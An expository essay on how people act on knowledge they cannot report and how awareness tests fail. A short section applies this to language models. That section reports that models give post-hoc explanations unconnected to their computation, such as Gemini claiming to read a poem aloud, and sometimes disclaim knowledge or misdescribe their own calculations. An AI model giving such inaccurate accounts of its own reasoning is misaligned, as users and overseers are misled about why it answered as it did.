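# Acting on knowledge one cannot report: the evidence from people and what it means for AI explanations

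## What it means to act on knowledge one cannot report

Implicit knowledge is knowledge that guides what a person does but that the person cannot put into words. Many everyday skills depend on it. Most people who ride a bicycle cannot explain how they stay upright. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, pointed out that a cyclist may even have a mistaken idea of how he does it and still ride.

Catching a ball is a better case to study because researchers have a good idea of what information the catcher uses. As a fielder watches a ball coming straight toward them, the angle of their gaze above the horizontal changes. If the ball will drop short, the angle rises and then falls. If it will pass overhead, the angle rises faster and faster. If it will arrive at eye level, the angle keeps rising, but ever more slowly, even while the ball is coming down. Fielders run at whatever speed keeps the angle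 rising in this last way, which brings them to the right spot at the same time as the ball.

Hardly anyone can say that they use the angle of their gaze to catch a ball. Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, asked 18 people who thought themselves better than average at ball games how they would know whether to run forwards or back. Only one mentioned the angle of gaze, a physics graduate student who worked it out during the interview and got its use wrong. Some of the others put their skill down to "experience" but could not say what they had learned from it. The rest said that they looked at where the ball reached the top of its flight. This cannot be right, because fielders set off in the correct direction before the ball gets there, and nothing in their view marks the moment when it does.

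People can choose well using knowledge they cannot state, and some will sincerely give a wrong account of how they chose. This raises the questions of what evidence would show that this has happened and when to believe someone's account of their own decision. The same questions now arise for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which produce fluent explanations of their answers whenever a user asks.

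### Content, possession and cause

"She can't say how she knew" may mean that she cannot state what she knows, that she does not realise she knows it, or that she does not realise it produced her choice. These failures often occur together, but each can occur without the other two.

People can be aware that they know something without being able to state what they know. A native speaker who hears an ungrammatical sentence can be sure that it is wrong, and say that she knows this from her command of the language, but be unable to state the rule. In *Measuring unconscious knowledge*, Dienes and Scott use this case to separate structural knowledge (of the rules or patterns themselves) from judgment knowledge (that a particular item fits them). When only the judgment knowledge is conscious, they call the result intuition. A researcher who checked only whether the speaker's confidence rose and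 fell with her accuracy would miss this distinction and wrongly conclude that all her grammatical knowledge was conscious.

A person can also give the right answer and not know that it is more than a guess. Dienes and Scott had 25 volunteers copy out strings of letters that followed a hidden set of rules, then judge whether new strings followed the same rules, and say after each judgment what it rested on. One option was "guess", meaning that they could just as well have flipped a coin. On the strings where they chose that option, they still did better than a coin. The verdict itself came out correctly, and what they could not report was that they had any grounds for it. (They could not state the rules either, so the failure stands alone only as regards the judgment.)

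People can remember learning something, and say what they learned, without recognising it as a cause of their later answers. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, had 81 students memorise pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent, expecting the pair to bring "Tide" to mind. Across eight such pairs, memorising the words doubled the frequency of the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Asked immediately afterwards to explain their answers, almost none of the students mentioned a word pair, though nearly all could recall nearly all the pairs. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

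When the experimenters asked directly whether the word pairs might have had an effect, about a third of the students said yes. Many of them were probably guessing at what sounded likely rather than reporting an influence they had noticed. Nisbett and Wilson compared the number of students who reported an influence with the number the pairs had probably influenced. For some target words, nobody reported an influence, and for another, more than twice as many students reported one as could plausibly have been influenced.

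### Five explanations of the gap

Someone who acts on information they do not mention may be unable to report it, but there are other possible explanations. The experimenter may have asked about the wrong thing, or asked after the person had forgotten. The person may have withheld the answer, or given a reason that is true of them but did not cause the action. The same explanations arise in the long dispute over the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game in which players seem to make good choices before they can explain them.

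Reed and colleagues favour inaccessibility as the explanation for why people cannot report the rule they use to catch a ball. They think the rule is stored in the strengths of connections between neurons, a form that does not translate into concepts and so cannot be put into words. They cite a simulation in which a small artificial network received the changing angle of gaze as input and produced acceleration, backwards or forwards, as output. After about 50 rounds of selection it ran just as fielders do, although it contained no sentence stating the rule. The sceptics Shanks and St. John argued in 1994 that nobody should expect people to report connection strengths, so failing to do so is no evidence of unconscious knowledge. Reed and colleagues therefore stopped asking about the rule and asked about its input, because anyone can tell whether their eyes are moving up or down.

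The possibility that the question asked about the wrong thing is harder to dismiss in general. Reed and colleagues describe a study in which people balanced on a platform and tracked a moving target. They improved on a 25-second segment that kept recurring, apparently without noticing the repetition. Critics later found other regularities in the target's path that participants could more plausibly have learned, so their failure to mention the repetition shows rather little. A question about the right thing can also be too hard, because people sometimes recognise an answer they could not have produced unaided.

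To deal with that, Reed and colleagues gave nine students seven descriptions of how the gaze might move, had them catch balls while attending to their own gaze, and asked them to pick a description after every throw. This helped somewhat. For balls caught in front of the face, accuracy was 0.53 on a scale up to 1, compared with 0.28 for an earlier group who had only imagined the flight and described it in their own words. With so few people, though, the difference was of borderline statistical significance. On the catch closest to eye level, only one of the nine students chose the correct description. Two chose a description in which the gaze drops sharply at the last moment, although film showed that their gaze had risen throughout.

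When people are questioned after an event, their answers depend on memory as well as awareness. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people can perceive something, respond to it and retain no memory of it. They also concede that they questioned their own participants seconds or minutes afterwards, and that someone coached in self-observation and interrupted in mid-thought might report more accurately. The students in the detergent study clearly remembered the word pairs, but they might have thought briefly of the sea and forgotten that thought before the interview.

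People may withhold an answer because they are unsure of it or because it sounds foolish. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings and favoured the pair on the far right over the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Virtually all denied that position had affected their choice, though Nisbett and Wilson admit that some may have done so to avoid looking silly. This explanation fits the ball catchers poorly, because someone holding back a faint hunch doesn't usually give a wrong answer with confidence. When Reed and colleagues asked 24 students to describe how their gaze would move for five different flights, accuracy ranged from 98% down to 28%, but the students were about equally confident each time.

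The remaining case is a reason that is true but was not the cause. A student's mother may well use Tide, for example, even if that is not why the student named it. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1931 experiment in which the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone holding one to reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. Maier would walk past and set a cord swinging, and most people then had the idea within 45 seconds. He had earlier shown some of them a different hint, a weight twirling on a cord, which he had established was no help. Every one of these people credited the useless hint and denied that the useful one had played a part. They correctly remembered seeing the twirling weight but were wrong to think it had helped them.

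Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that a choice usually has several causes. If a student was already half thinking of Tide because his mother uses it, and the word pair tipped the balance, then "my mother uses it" is incomplete but not false. An experiment that varies one factor can show that this factor mattered, but not that the other factors the person mentioned did not.

### Why researchers rely on what people say

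Nobody can observe another person's consciousness directly, so researchers ask people what they experience. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, note that many researchers treat these reports as the gold-standard marker of consciousness, even though they can be wrong. One reason to rely on reports comes from higher-order thought theory, which Dienes and Scott follow. It holds that a mental state is conscious when the person also has a thought that they are in it. Patients with blindsight respond to objects that they say they cannot see. On this theory, they do see the objects but lack the further thought "I see that". If the theory is right, asking people about their mental states is the most direct way to find out which ones are conscious. Dienes and Scott acknowledge that not everyone accepts the theory.

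Another reason is that other kinds of evidence support human reports. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, a 2026 preprint, argues that these reports are useful as evidence because a large body of behavioural, neural, developmental and physiological findings agrees with them.

People's reports are only a substitute for a direct measure of what they are conscious of, and they can mislead in both directions. A person may be conscious of something and unable to say so. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, observes that people who can neither speak nor write presumably still introspect. A person may also report something correctly without inner access to it. Most of the students in the ball-catching study correctly described how their gaze would move for a ball that fell short or flew overhead. Reed and colleagues suspect that the students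 pictured the flight from the side and assumed that the gaze follows the ball, a mistaken theory that happens to give the right answer in those cases. The tests therefore measure reportable knowledge, meaning what a person can state when asked well. Concluding that a person's other knowledge is unconscious requires a further inference.

### Reports from language models

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It converts the text it is given into numbers and puts them through many layers of calculation. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. At the end it has a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The system picks a word or piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process. These additions form the output text, which is normally all that a user sees.

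Many models now write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought is ordinary output text, but it can influence the answer because it comes first. If a user requests an explanation afterwards, the model generates new text with its earlier answer as part of the input. This explanation came too late to affect the answer, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that it reflects the calculation behind it.

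In late 2024, Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The description had six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model could not do. Nor was it a model that writes a chain of thought before answering. Comșa and Shanahan allow that parts of the description might loosely match something real, since "thinking about" elephants could correspond to activations that represent elephants. But they judge that the model was imitating human writers' accounts of their work, which were plentiful in its training text.

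The failures found in people have rough counterparts in AI models. According to Lindsey, who works at the AI company Anthropic, models sometimes disclaim knowledge they have, and sometimes misdescribe how they do a calculation. Withholding also has a parallel. Some of Anthropic's older models tended to decline questions about their internal states, and versions the company had trained to avoid refusals did better on those questions.

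None of this requires a view on whether a language model experiences anything. A model trained on human testimony can produce "I feel anxious" or "I am uncertain" simply because people write such sentences, without the supporting evidence that makes those words credible when a person says them. But researchers can ask whether a report depends on the state it describes. Lindsey requires, among other things, that the report be accurate and that it would have been different if the internal state had been different. A model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" meets the first condition but can fail the second, because it may have picked up the phrase in training without inspecting anything. Researchers can test the second condition by changing a model's activations directly and seeing whether its report changes with them, an intervention they cannot make as precisely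 in a fielder's brain.

When applied to an AI system, "introspection" means a report with this kind of causal dependence and implies nothing about experience. Comșa and Shanahan write "internal states" instead of the philosophers' term "mental states" to keep consciousness out of the definition, and Lindsey also sets aside the question of subjective experience. A user who wants to know why a model gave a certain answer can do the same. The user needs a faithful explanation, which names the factors that caused the output.

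## How conscious knowledge is tested and how the tests fail

Most experiments on unconscious knowledge use two tests. A performance test shows whether people have learned something, for instance by whether they respond faster to a recurring pattern. An awareness test, such as an interview or a recognition test, shows whether they can report what they learned. If people do better than chance on the performance test but not on the awareness test, the result is called a dissociation, and the experimenter usually concludes that the knowledge was unconscious.

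That conclusion depends on a null result. Reber (2013) points out that researchers define implicit memory by what is absent, and that nobody can prove a negative. Someone who scores at chance on an awareness test may know nothing consciously, or the test may have missed what they know.

Ideally, experimenters would measure awareness during learning, but asking people about a pattern draws their attention to it. Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, describe an experiment in which people watched pairs of pictures. When the experimenters asked them during learning what kind of picture they expected next, the share of pairings they seemed to know on a later test rose from 18% to 77%. Researchers therefore usually test awareness afterwards and infer what people knew while they were learning.

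### What an awareness test has to do

Shanks and St. John set two conditions that an experiment must meet to show that people are unaware of what they have learned. The information criterion requires the awareness test to cover the information that actually improved performance. The sensitivity criterion requires the test to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge, or at least as much of it as the performance test does.

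They applied both to a well-known 1987 experiment by Pawel Lewicki and colleagues. A digit appeared in one of the four quarters of a screen, and people pressed the button for that quarter as fast as they could. The trials came in groups of seven. On the seventh, the digit was hard to find among many others, but rules determined its location from where it had appeared on the first, third, fourth and sixth trials. Over 4,608 of these groups, people became faster on the seventh trial. They slowed down when the experimenters changed the rules, so they had learned something about the sequence. Yet none of them could state a rule, or even say which four of the six earlier trials mattered.

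But people did not need the full rule to speed up, because the sixth trial alone was a useful clue. When the digit appeared in one particular quarter on that trial, it was twice as likely to turn up next in two of the quarters as in the other two. Someone who noticed only this could have looked in the likelier places first. Lewicki and colleagues would still have classed that person as unaware, because they accepted only a complete sequence of five locations. The experiment therefore fails the information criterion.

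The interview probably fails the sensitivity criterion too. People had the screen, the keys and the digit's last position as memory cues while they were pressing buttons, but not during the interview. An interview can therefore miss conscious knowledge that a recognition test would reveal. Some people may also have left out fragments they knew because they thought the experimenters wanted whole rules.

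Shanks and St. John showed that if anyone had consciously noticed the clue in the sixth trial, the interview would not have revealed it. They did not show that anyone had. They also argue that an experiment can meet their criteria, and cite a 1992 study by Peter Lovibond. He showed people two pictures, of flowers or mushrooms, and gave them an electric shock after one of them. Throughout, they moved a pointer to show how strongly they expected a shock. Some people gave no sign, with the pointer or in a later interview, that they had connected the picture with the shock. They also did not sweat more when they saw it. If they had sweated more, Lovibond would have had good evidence of unconscious learning.

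In 2014, Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, kept both criteria, renaming the first one "relevance", and added reliability and immediacy. By reliability they mean that nothing should affect people's answers that does not also affect their behaviour. The stocking study described earlier breaks this rule if some shoppers denied an effect of position to avoid looking silly. (Psychologists more often use "reliability" for whether a test gives the same score twice.)

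Immediacy means asking during the behaviour, if this does not change it, or as soon as possible afterwards. In 2009, Guillaume and colleagues measured how much people sweated before each choice in a 100-card gambling game, but asked what they knew about the decks only after the game. Sweating and knowledge were not significantly correlated, which might suggest that they influence choice separately. In *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, their reply to critics of the review, Shanks and Newell object that the questions came too late. The questions were also too coarse to detect partial knowledge, since they asked such things as whether a deck would win or lose money on average.

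Newell and Shanks think the stocking study also fails the relevance criterion, because the shoppers may not have been responding to position. Suppose a shopper examined the pairs from left to right and preferred each new pair if it seemed no worse than the one before. Since all four pairs were identical, she would end up with the one on the far right. She could truthfully say that she had judged quality and had not cared about position. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one, a choice nobody would attribute to the unconscious influence of Thursday.

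The philosopher Louise Antony, who commented on the review, asked why no shopper mentioned such a rule if they were using one. Shanks and Newell replied that the shoppers did mention the important part, the comparison of quality. But a shopper who says that the pair on the right is better made is still mistaken, and her answer does not explain why she chose it.

### Subjective and objective measures

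Subjective measures of awareness rely on what people say about their own knowledge, such as how confident they are or whether they saw anything. Objective measures instead use people's choices among fixed answers, for example when they pick which of two patterns they have seen before. Someone with no knowledge of the patterns would get about half of these two-choice questions right by guessing.

*Consciousness Under the Spotlight* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2024) traces efforts to measure awareness back to the late 19th century. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) describes one of the earliest experiments, in which Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow applied two slightly different pressures to a person's finger. The person said which pressure was greater and rated their confidence from 0 to 3. Even when the rating was 0, meaning that it seemed senseless to answer, the answers were right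 more often than expected by chance.

Psychologists now call this reasoning the guessing criterion. If people perform above chance on the trials where they claim to be guessing, they have knowledge that they do not know they have. Dienes and Scott used this criterion when their volunteers judged strings of letters. Under the zero-correlation criterion, the experimenter checks across all the trials whether people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. If their confidence is no higher when they are right, they cannot tell knowing from guessing. Some researchers have people bet on their answers instead of rating their confidence.

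All these measures depend on how people use the words or the scale. A cautious person may say "guess" when she has a faint hunch, and a yes-or-no question gives her no way to report the hunch. When researchers gave blindsight patients a scale that included "a brief glimpse", the patients' ratings rose and fell with their accuracy. Shanks and Newell take this as a sign of degraded conscious vision. Critics replied that the patients may have been reporting a feeling that they could answer, rather than a glimpse.

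The zero-correlation criterion can also count unconscious knowledge as conscious, as in the earlier example of the native speaker. Finding no correlation in a small sample is also weak evidence that there is none. In one study Shanks cites, awareness and performance scores had a nonsignificant correlation of 0.14, but the data were compatible with any correlation from −0.42 to 0.62.

An objective measure does not depend on how people describe their experience, but people may choose correctly by using the unconscious knowledge that the experimenter wants to exclude. Micher, Mazenko and Lamy (2024) argue in *Unconscious Processing Contaminates Objective Measures of Conscious Perception* that this happens. They briefly showed people a stimulus that could influence their response to a later one. When people rated the first stimulus as invisible, it affected only their fast responses, but when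 they had seen it, it affected slow responses as well. Since the patterns differ, Micher and colleagues conclude that people who reported seeing nothing had not seen the stimulus even faintly. If so, their above-chance choices about it reflect unconscious processing.

*Learning to suppress a distractor may not be unconscious* points out that if unconscious knowledge can raise scores on an awareness test, as this argument claims, the test gives little information about awareness whatever the result. Researchers cannot treat chance scores as proof that people are unaware and also dismiss above-chance scores as intuition.

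### How selection makes aware people look unaware

A group as a whole often scores above chance on the awareness test. Many researchers then exclude the people who did well and analyse the rest, assuming that anyone who scored at chance must have been unaware. A small calculation shows why this assumption is wrong.

Suppose that 100 people have the same knowledge, all of it conscious, and that it gives each of them a 60% chance of answering any question correctly on both a performance test and an awareness test. The awareness test has ten questions with two possible answers each, so guessing would give an average score of five. These people should average six, but some will score higher and some lower by chance. The binomial probability of scoring five or less is 0.367, so about 37 of the 100 will do so and look unaware, with an average score of 4.4. Their bad luck on the awareness test doesn't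 affect their performance test, where they still average 60%. The researcher seems to have found 37 people who perform well without awareness, although all 100 are equally aware.

Shanks explains this as regression to the mean. People picked for an extreme score on one test tend to be closer to average on another, because the extreme score was partly luck. If *z* is the distance from the group's average in standard deviations and *r* is the correlation between the two tests, the expected result is

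*z*(performance) = *r* × *z*(awareness).

In the example, people's scores differ only by luck, so the correlation is zero and the low scorers return all the way to the average. When people do differ in awareness, those with low scores are usually less aware than the rest, but not as unaware as their scores suggest. The effect also works in reverse, so people picked for doing badly on the performance test would average 60% on the awareness test.

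Shanks found the same effect in an experiment he ran with a colleague. Forty people searched for a letter T among Ls, and some of the layouts recurred. People learn to find the T faster in recurring layouts, which is called contextual cuing. To test awareness, the experimenters replaced the T with another L and asked people which quarter of the screen the T belonged in. The group scored 31%, where chance was 25%. Fourteen people scored at or below chance, yet their speed advantage in recurring layouts was 116 milliseconds, compared with 81 milliseconds for the whole group.

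Those fourteen, who would usually be judged to have learned the layouts unconsciously, then took more of the same awareness test. Nine improved, two did worse, and their average rose by eight percentage points. Across all forty people, scores on the two parts of the test correlated at only 0.37, so a low score on one part did not reliably show what a person knew.

A prominent 2012 claim that people can do subtraction unconsciously has the same problem. Sklar and colleagues showed 42 people sums that were supposed to be invisible, and 34 of the people scored above chance on a question about the first digit. The researchers excluded 25 people and based their conclusion on the other 17. Sklar and two colleagues disputed the regression argument in 2021, and *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection* replies to them.

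None of this proves that the excluded or selected people were aware. Shanks accepts that a group containing some truly unaware people would produce the same pattern, so selecting low scorers cannot show whether they were aware. In both experiments, the people classed as unaware showed a slightly larger effect than the full group. Regression to the mean alone does not predict this, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

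The same difficulty arises when researchers select trials instead of people, as the guessing criterion requires. Dienes, in *When does selecting out conscious trials create regression to the mean?*, calls selecting trials a standard strategy in the field. Schmidt, Lee and Wolkersdorfer argue that trials with low visibility ratings can come from conditions in which people could tell the stimuli apart quite well.

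One remedy is to select people using half of the awareness test and measure their awareness with the other half. *Avoiding pitfalls* (Leganes-Fonteneau, Scott and colleagues, 2021) proposes classing people as unaware using a Bayes factor, which compares how probable their score would be with and without knowledge. In the example above, someone who was guessing would score exactly five about 25% of the time, and someone with 60% accuracy would do so about 20% of the time, so a score of five hardly favours either explanation. Using 100 questions instead of ten would also help, because only about 3% of the people in the example would then score half or less.

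Shanks would prefer researchers to avoid selecting unaware participants by making everyone unaware. In the 1890s, Boris Sidis placed a card so far away that people saw only a blurred dot, and they still named the character on it much more often than chance. Regression to the mean cannot explain this result, but the result depends on believing people who said they were only guessing.

### Tests too small to find awareness

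A whole group can also appear to score at chance because the test was too small to show otherwise. Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015), in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, reviewed 73 studies of contextual cuing with 181 statistical tests of awareness. Of these tests, 21.5% were significant, when only about 5% should have been by accident if nobody had been aware. The other 78.5% were not significant, which on its own fits the usual view that people learn the layouts unconsciously.

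Vadillo and colleagues could calculate how far people scored above chance for 96 of the tests. The average was 0.31 standard deviations, and it was still 0.16 after they removed every test that had found significant awareness. According to Shanks, the average power of these tests was about 0.2, which means a typical test would detect real awareness only about one time in five. An experiment needs more than 80 participants to detect an effect of 0.31 standard deviations four times out of five.

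Journals sometimes prefer significant results, which could have inflated the figures. If it had, the significant results should have come mostly from small, noisy experiments, where chance findings are more common. Vadillo and colleagues instead found that tests with more questions were more likely to detect awareness. In one experiment, awareness was not significant with 24 questions but was significant with 96.

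Vadillo and colleagues' figures support the claim that people on average knew a little about the layouts when tested, but not the stronger conclusion they draw, that the learning in these experiments was conscious. This knowledge may not have made people faster, and anyone who accepts Micher and colleagues' argument could attribute the scores to unconscious knowledge. The figures are still a serious problem for the original studies, which relied on people being unaware of the layouts.

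Researchers can also make a mistake by comparing a significant result on one test with a non-significant result on another without testing whether the two results differ. *Neural correlates of unconscious processing in functional magnetic resonance imaging*, a reanalysis of 16 brain-imaging studies, argues that this mistake has probably led the field to overestimate how much people process unconsciously.

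### The 2014 review and its critics

Newell and Shanks examined research on how people combine several cues into a judgment, whether they decide better after a distraction than after deliberate thought, and how they choose under uncertainty. They found little convincing evidence of unconscious influences in any of these areas and concluded that theories of decision-making should not give such influences a prominent role.

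Newell and Shanks presume that a decision is conscious until someone shows otherwise. Ap Dijksterhuis, who had argued that people should think less about complex decisions, and several colleagues object that the presumption should be the reverse. Shanks and Newell reply that reportable beliefs plainly cause behaviour. For example, people press a light switch because they believe it works, and stop if someone tells them it is disconnected. Shanks and Newell know of no equally clear case for a belief that people cannot report. This is a good argument that some decisions have conscious causes, but it does not show that all decisions do.

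Dijksterhuis and colleagues also objected that the review cited studies selectively. They pointed to a meta-analysis of the conditions in which distraction is most likely to help. Shanks and Newell answered that Nieuwenstein and van Rijn had since designed an experiment around those conditions and found no benefit from distraction.

Shanks and Newell's answer to another alleged omission is less convincing. In 2008, Soon and colleagues had people press a left or right button whenever they liked, and found brain activity that predicted the choice several seconds before people said they had decided. Shanks and Newell suggest that people may be conscious of a growing preference before they would call it a decision, but they speak of tens or hundreds of milliseconds, much less than the several seconds in the study.

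McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014), in *Why decision making may not require awareness*, agreed that there is little evidence for an "intelligent" unconscious but thought readers might wrongly rule out all unconscious influences. They were also uneasy about the immediacy criterion, because questions during a task could push people into a conscious strategy. Newell and Shanks had cited an experiment in which such questions made no difference to performance. As McLaren and colleagues point out, this is itself a null result, and people can reach the same score by different strategies.

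Their best evidence comes from experiments in which people learned by trial and error to sort green squares with two keys. In one version the squares differed in brightness, which the experimenters did not mention. Later, people sorted squares with a much wider range of brightness. Those who could say that brightness mattered did better as the squares became more extreme. Those who could not did best on squares slightly more extreme than the ones they had trained on, and worse beyond that, as pigeons do in similar experiments. Psychologists call this pattern peak shift.

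McLaren and colleagues admit that their awareness test fails the sensitivity criterion, but their argument does not depend on anyone scoring at chance. Putting some people in the wrong group would have made the two groups look more alike, so this kind of error cannot easily explain why their results had different shapes. Shanks and Newell call the evidence impressive and ask for a version that tests awareness during the task. Shanks and St. John had already recommended looking for such differences in kind. The best example they knew of was an experiment in which a distracting task seemed to harm one type of learning and help another, but the result had failed to replicate.

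Shlomi Sher and Piotr Winkielman object more generally that the ability to report knowledge is separate from the ability to use it, so people may well use knowledge they cannot report. They challenge Shanks and Newell to describe a mind in which this could not happen. Shanks and Newell decline and accept that it is possible in theory. But they think that many mental states are reportable by nature, and that in practice use and report go together far more closely than most psychologists have assumed. They agree with Sher and Winkielman that researchers have an incentive to find an effect on behaviour and to miss it in people's reports.

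The two sides can also read the same evidence differently. Shanks and Newell cite Reed and colleagues' ball-catching research as showing that people know a surprising amount about the cues they use, but Reed and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite.

Shanks and Newell expect researchers to eventually establish unconscious influences in some conditions, but leave open whether these will turn out to be trivial. Later work has not settled the matter. *In Search of an Integrative Method to Study Unconscious Processing* describes a field alternating between claims of sophisticated unconscious processing and attempts to explain those claims as errors of method.

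## Learning rules and sequences without being able to state them

Psychologists use the term implicit learning for picking up a regularity without trying to and, supposedly, without being able to state it. Much of the evidence comes from three laboratory tasks, in which people judge whether strings of letters follow a hidden grammar, press keys in response to a moving target, or manage an imaginary factory. In each task they come to act as though they know the experimenter's rule, yet few can say what it is. Critics reply that most of these people learned something simpler instead of the rule, and could have reported it if asked.

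### Judging strings of letters

The psychologist Arthur Reber introduced the grammar task in 1967. An artificial grammar specifies which letters may begin a string and which may come next. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, used one with five letters: M, R, T, V and X. It allows many kinds of string, including these two:

- M, then one or more Ts, then V, with an optional T at the end
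- V, then X, then one or more Rs, with an optional M at the end

MTTV and VXRM are therefore legal. MXVT is illegal because X cannot follow M.

People first memorise a list of letter strings, often about 20, without being told that the strings follow rules. The experimenter then says that rules governed the order of the letters, but not what the rules are, and asks people to judge which new strings also follow the rules. They typically get 60% to 70% right, compared with 50% for guessing, but cannot describe the rules in much detail. Reber concluded that they had unconsciously abstracted the structure of the grammar.

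### Responding to a repeating sequence

The serial reaction time task, which Mary Jo Nissen and Peter Bullemer published in 1987, measures learning by speed. A target appears in one of four positions in a row, the person presses the key below it as fast as possible, and the target moves. For some people it follows a cycle of ten positions, which starts again without a pause. Numbered from left to right, the positions are:

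4, 2, 3, 1, 3, 2, 4, 3, 2, 1

People who practised this cycle sped up much more than people who saw the target move at random. Other experimenters switch the same people between a fixed order and a random one. If they respond more slowly when the fixed order ends, they have learned something about that order, because practice at pressing keys would help equally with both.

Many healthy people notice that something is repeating, so Nissen and Bullemer also tested patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking. The patients got faster too, even though they did not notice the sequence.

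As in Lewicki's experiment with the digits, people could respond faster after noticing only part of the pattern. For example, after position 3, the target goes to position 2 twice in every cycle, to position 1 once, and never to position 4.

### Running a sugar factory

Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent's 1984 task has no list to memorise. The person manages a simulated sugar factory and tries to hold its output at a target, such as 9,000 tons. On each turn they choose the size of the workforce, and the computer then calculates the output, counting workers in hundreds and sugar in thousands of tons:

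output = 2 × workforce − previous output + noise

The noise is −1, 0 or +1 at random. Suppose the factory has just produced 6 and the manager chooses a workforce of 8. The output will be 2 × 8 − 6 = 10, give or take 1. If it is exactly 10 and the manager keeps the same workforce, the next output will be 2 × 8 − 10 = 6, again give or take 1. The same workforce makes production first rise and then fall, so the rule is hard to spot.

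Practice made people better at controlling the factory but no better at answering questions about how it worked. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control. The improvement in their answers shows that the questions could detect some kinds of knowledge. Berry and Broadbent later had people run an imaginary bus company by adjusting the time between buses. As Perruchet and Pacteau recount, people again learned to make suitable adjustments without being able to state how the interval affected the number of passengers.

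The questions may still have covered the wrong knowledge. If the noise is left out, the equation can be rearranged to show which workforce will hit the target:

workforce = (target + previous output) ÷ 2

A manager who always picked a number about halfway between the last output and the target would therefore do very well. They could describe this habit but still be unable to predict what a different workforce would produce. Whether or not anyone played this way, someone who cannot describe the factory's equation may still be able to describe their own method.

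### Rules or fragments

Don Dulany and two colleagues made this objection to the grammar task in 1984. After memorising strings, people judged whether new strings were legal and marked the part that made each one legal or illegal. Dulany's team turned each person's marks into a set of small, imperfect rules, and these rules accounted for the person's judgments. The team concluded that people had consciously learned many such rules and had not learned the grammar.

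However, Perruchet and Pacteau point out that a mark can mean several things. Someone who crosses out the second T in a string such as MTRTR might think that T can never come fourth, that it cannot come next to last, or that it cannot follow R. They suspected that people mostly know which pairs of letters can occur. Reber's participants had often mentioned pairs when they described what they had learned.

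To test this, Perruchet and Pacteau had some students study 20 legal strings for ten minutes. Others spent the same time studying 51 separate letter pairs, each shown about as often as it had appeared in the strings. All the students then judged whole strings. Some illegal strings began with a letter that never starts a legal string, which students could not have learned from separate pairs. On the remaining strings, the students who had studied pairs got 61% right and those who had studied whole strings got 59%. The usual level of accuracy is therefore not evidence that anyone has learned a complex grammar.

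The standard test could hardly have shown more than this, because Perruchet and Pacteau found only one string in it, VRRRM, that would fool someone who knew the legal pairs and the legal first letters. They wrote a harder test in which half the illegal strings contained an impossible pair and the other half contained only legal pairs, with one in the wrong place. VRX is an example of the second kind. VR and RX both occur in the legal string MTTVRX, but no legal string begins with VR.

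Each student's score was the percentage of illegal strings they rejected minus the percentage of legal strings they rejected, so guessing gives zero. Students averaged 19.6 on strings with an impossible pair and 7.0 on strings with a misplaced one. Students who had studied random strings scored about zero on both. Knowledge of pairs therefore does not fully explain the results, but most of the remainder seems to concern the first pair in a string, so students may simply have remembered how strings began.

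Perruchet and Pacteau then asked whether people can report the pairs. Another 58 students studied the strings and rated each of the 25 possible pairs from 1 (sure it had not appeared) to 6 (sure it had). The average rating was 4.4 for pairs that had appeared and 3.3 for pairs that had not. Perruchet and Pacteau used these ratings to calculate how the students would have judged strings if they had rejected every string containing a pair they did not recognise. On the standard test, the calculated score was 18.9, compared with 17.2 for the students who took it.

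This close match shows that recognisable pairs would be enough to produce the usual accuracy, but not that people used them. Different students rated the pairs and judged the strings, so only the averages could be compared, and nobody checked whether an individual rejected the strings that contained pairs they had forgotten. Perruchet and Pacteau also adjusted the cutoff for counting a pair as recognised when a student would otherwise have rejected too few strings.

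Reber argued that people learn more than the letter pairs in the strings they study. In 1977 he and Lewis had people study legal strings and then solve anagrams by arranging letters into new ones. The frequencies of letter pairs in people's solutions correlated at 0.72 with the frequencies in the whole grammar, but at only 0.04 with those in the strings they had studied. People seemed to know the grammar as a whole better than the particular strings they had seen.

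Perruchet and Pacteau found an ordinary explanation. Pair frequencies varied far less in the studied strings than in the whole grammar, which makes a high correlation with the studied strings hard to obtain. Reber and Lewis had also made their anagrams by scrambling legal strings that people had not studied, so the available letters made people more likely to form the pairs in those strings.

Knowlton and Squire (1996) ran a better test of the fragment account in *Artificial Grammar Learning Depends on Implicit Acquisition*. They counted how often each pair and triple of letters in a test string had appeared during learning, and averaged the counts to get the string's "chunk strength". They wrote legal and illegal strings with almost equal chunk strength, 7.2 and 7.0. People with normal memory still accepted 63.5% of the legal strings and only 41.5% of the illegal ones. Knowlton and Squire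 took this to mean that people learn something about the rules as well as the chunks.

An illegal string can match a legal one on average even if one of its pairs never appeared, as long as its other pairs appeared often, but someone who rejects strings with unfamiliar pairs will still catch it. Illegal strings whose only fault was a misplaced chunk are more informative. When their chunks were common, people accepted 60% of them, almost as many as the legal strings with common chunks (65%). When their chunks were rare, people accepted 42%, compared with 63% of the legal strings with rare chunks. Familiarity with pairs explains the result for common chunks well, but it explains the result for rare chunks rather badly.

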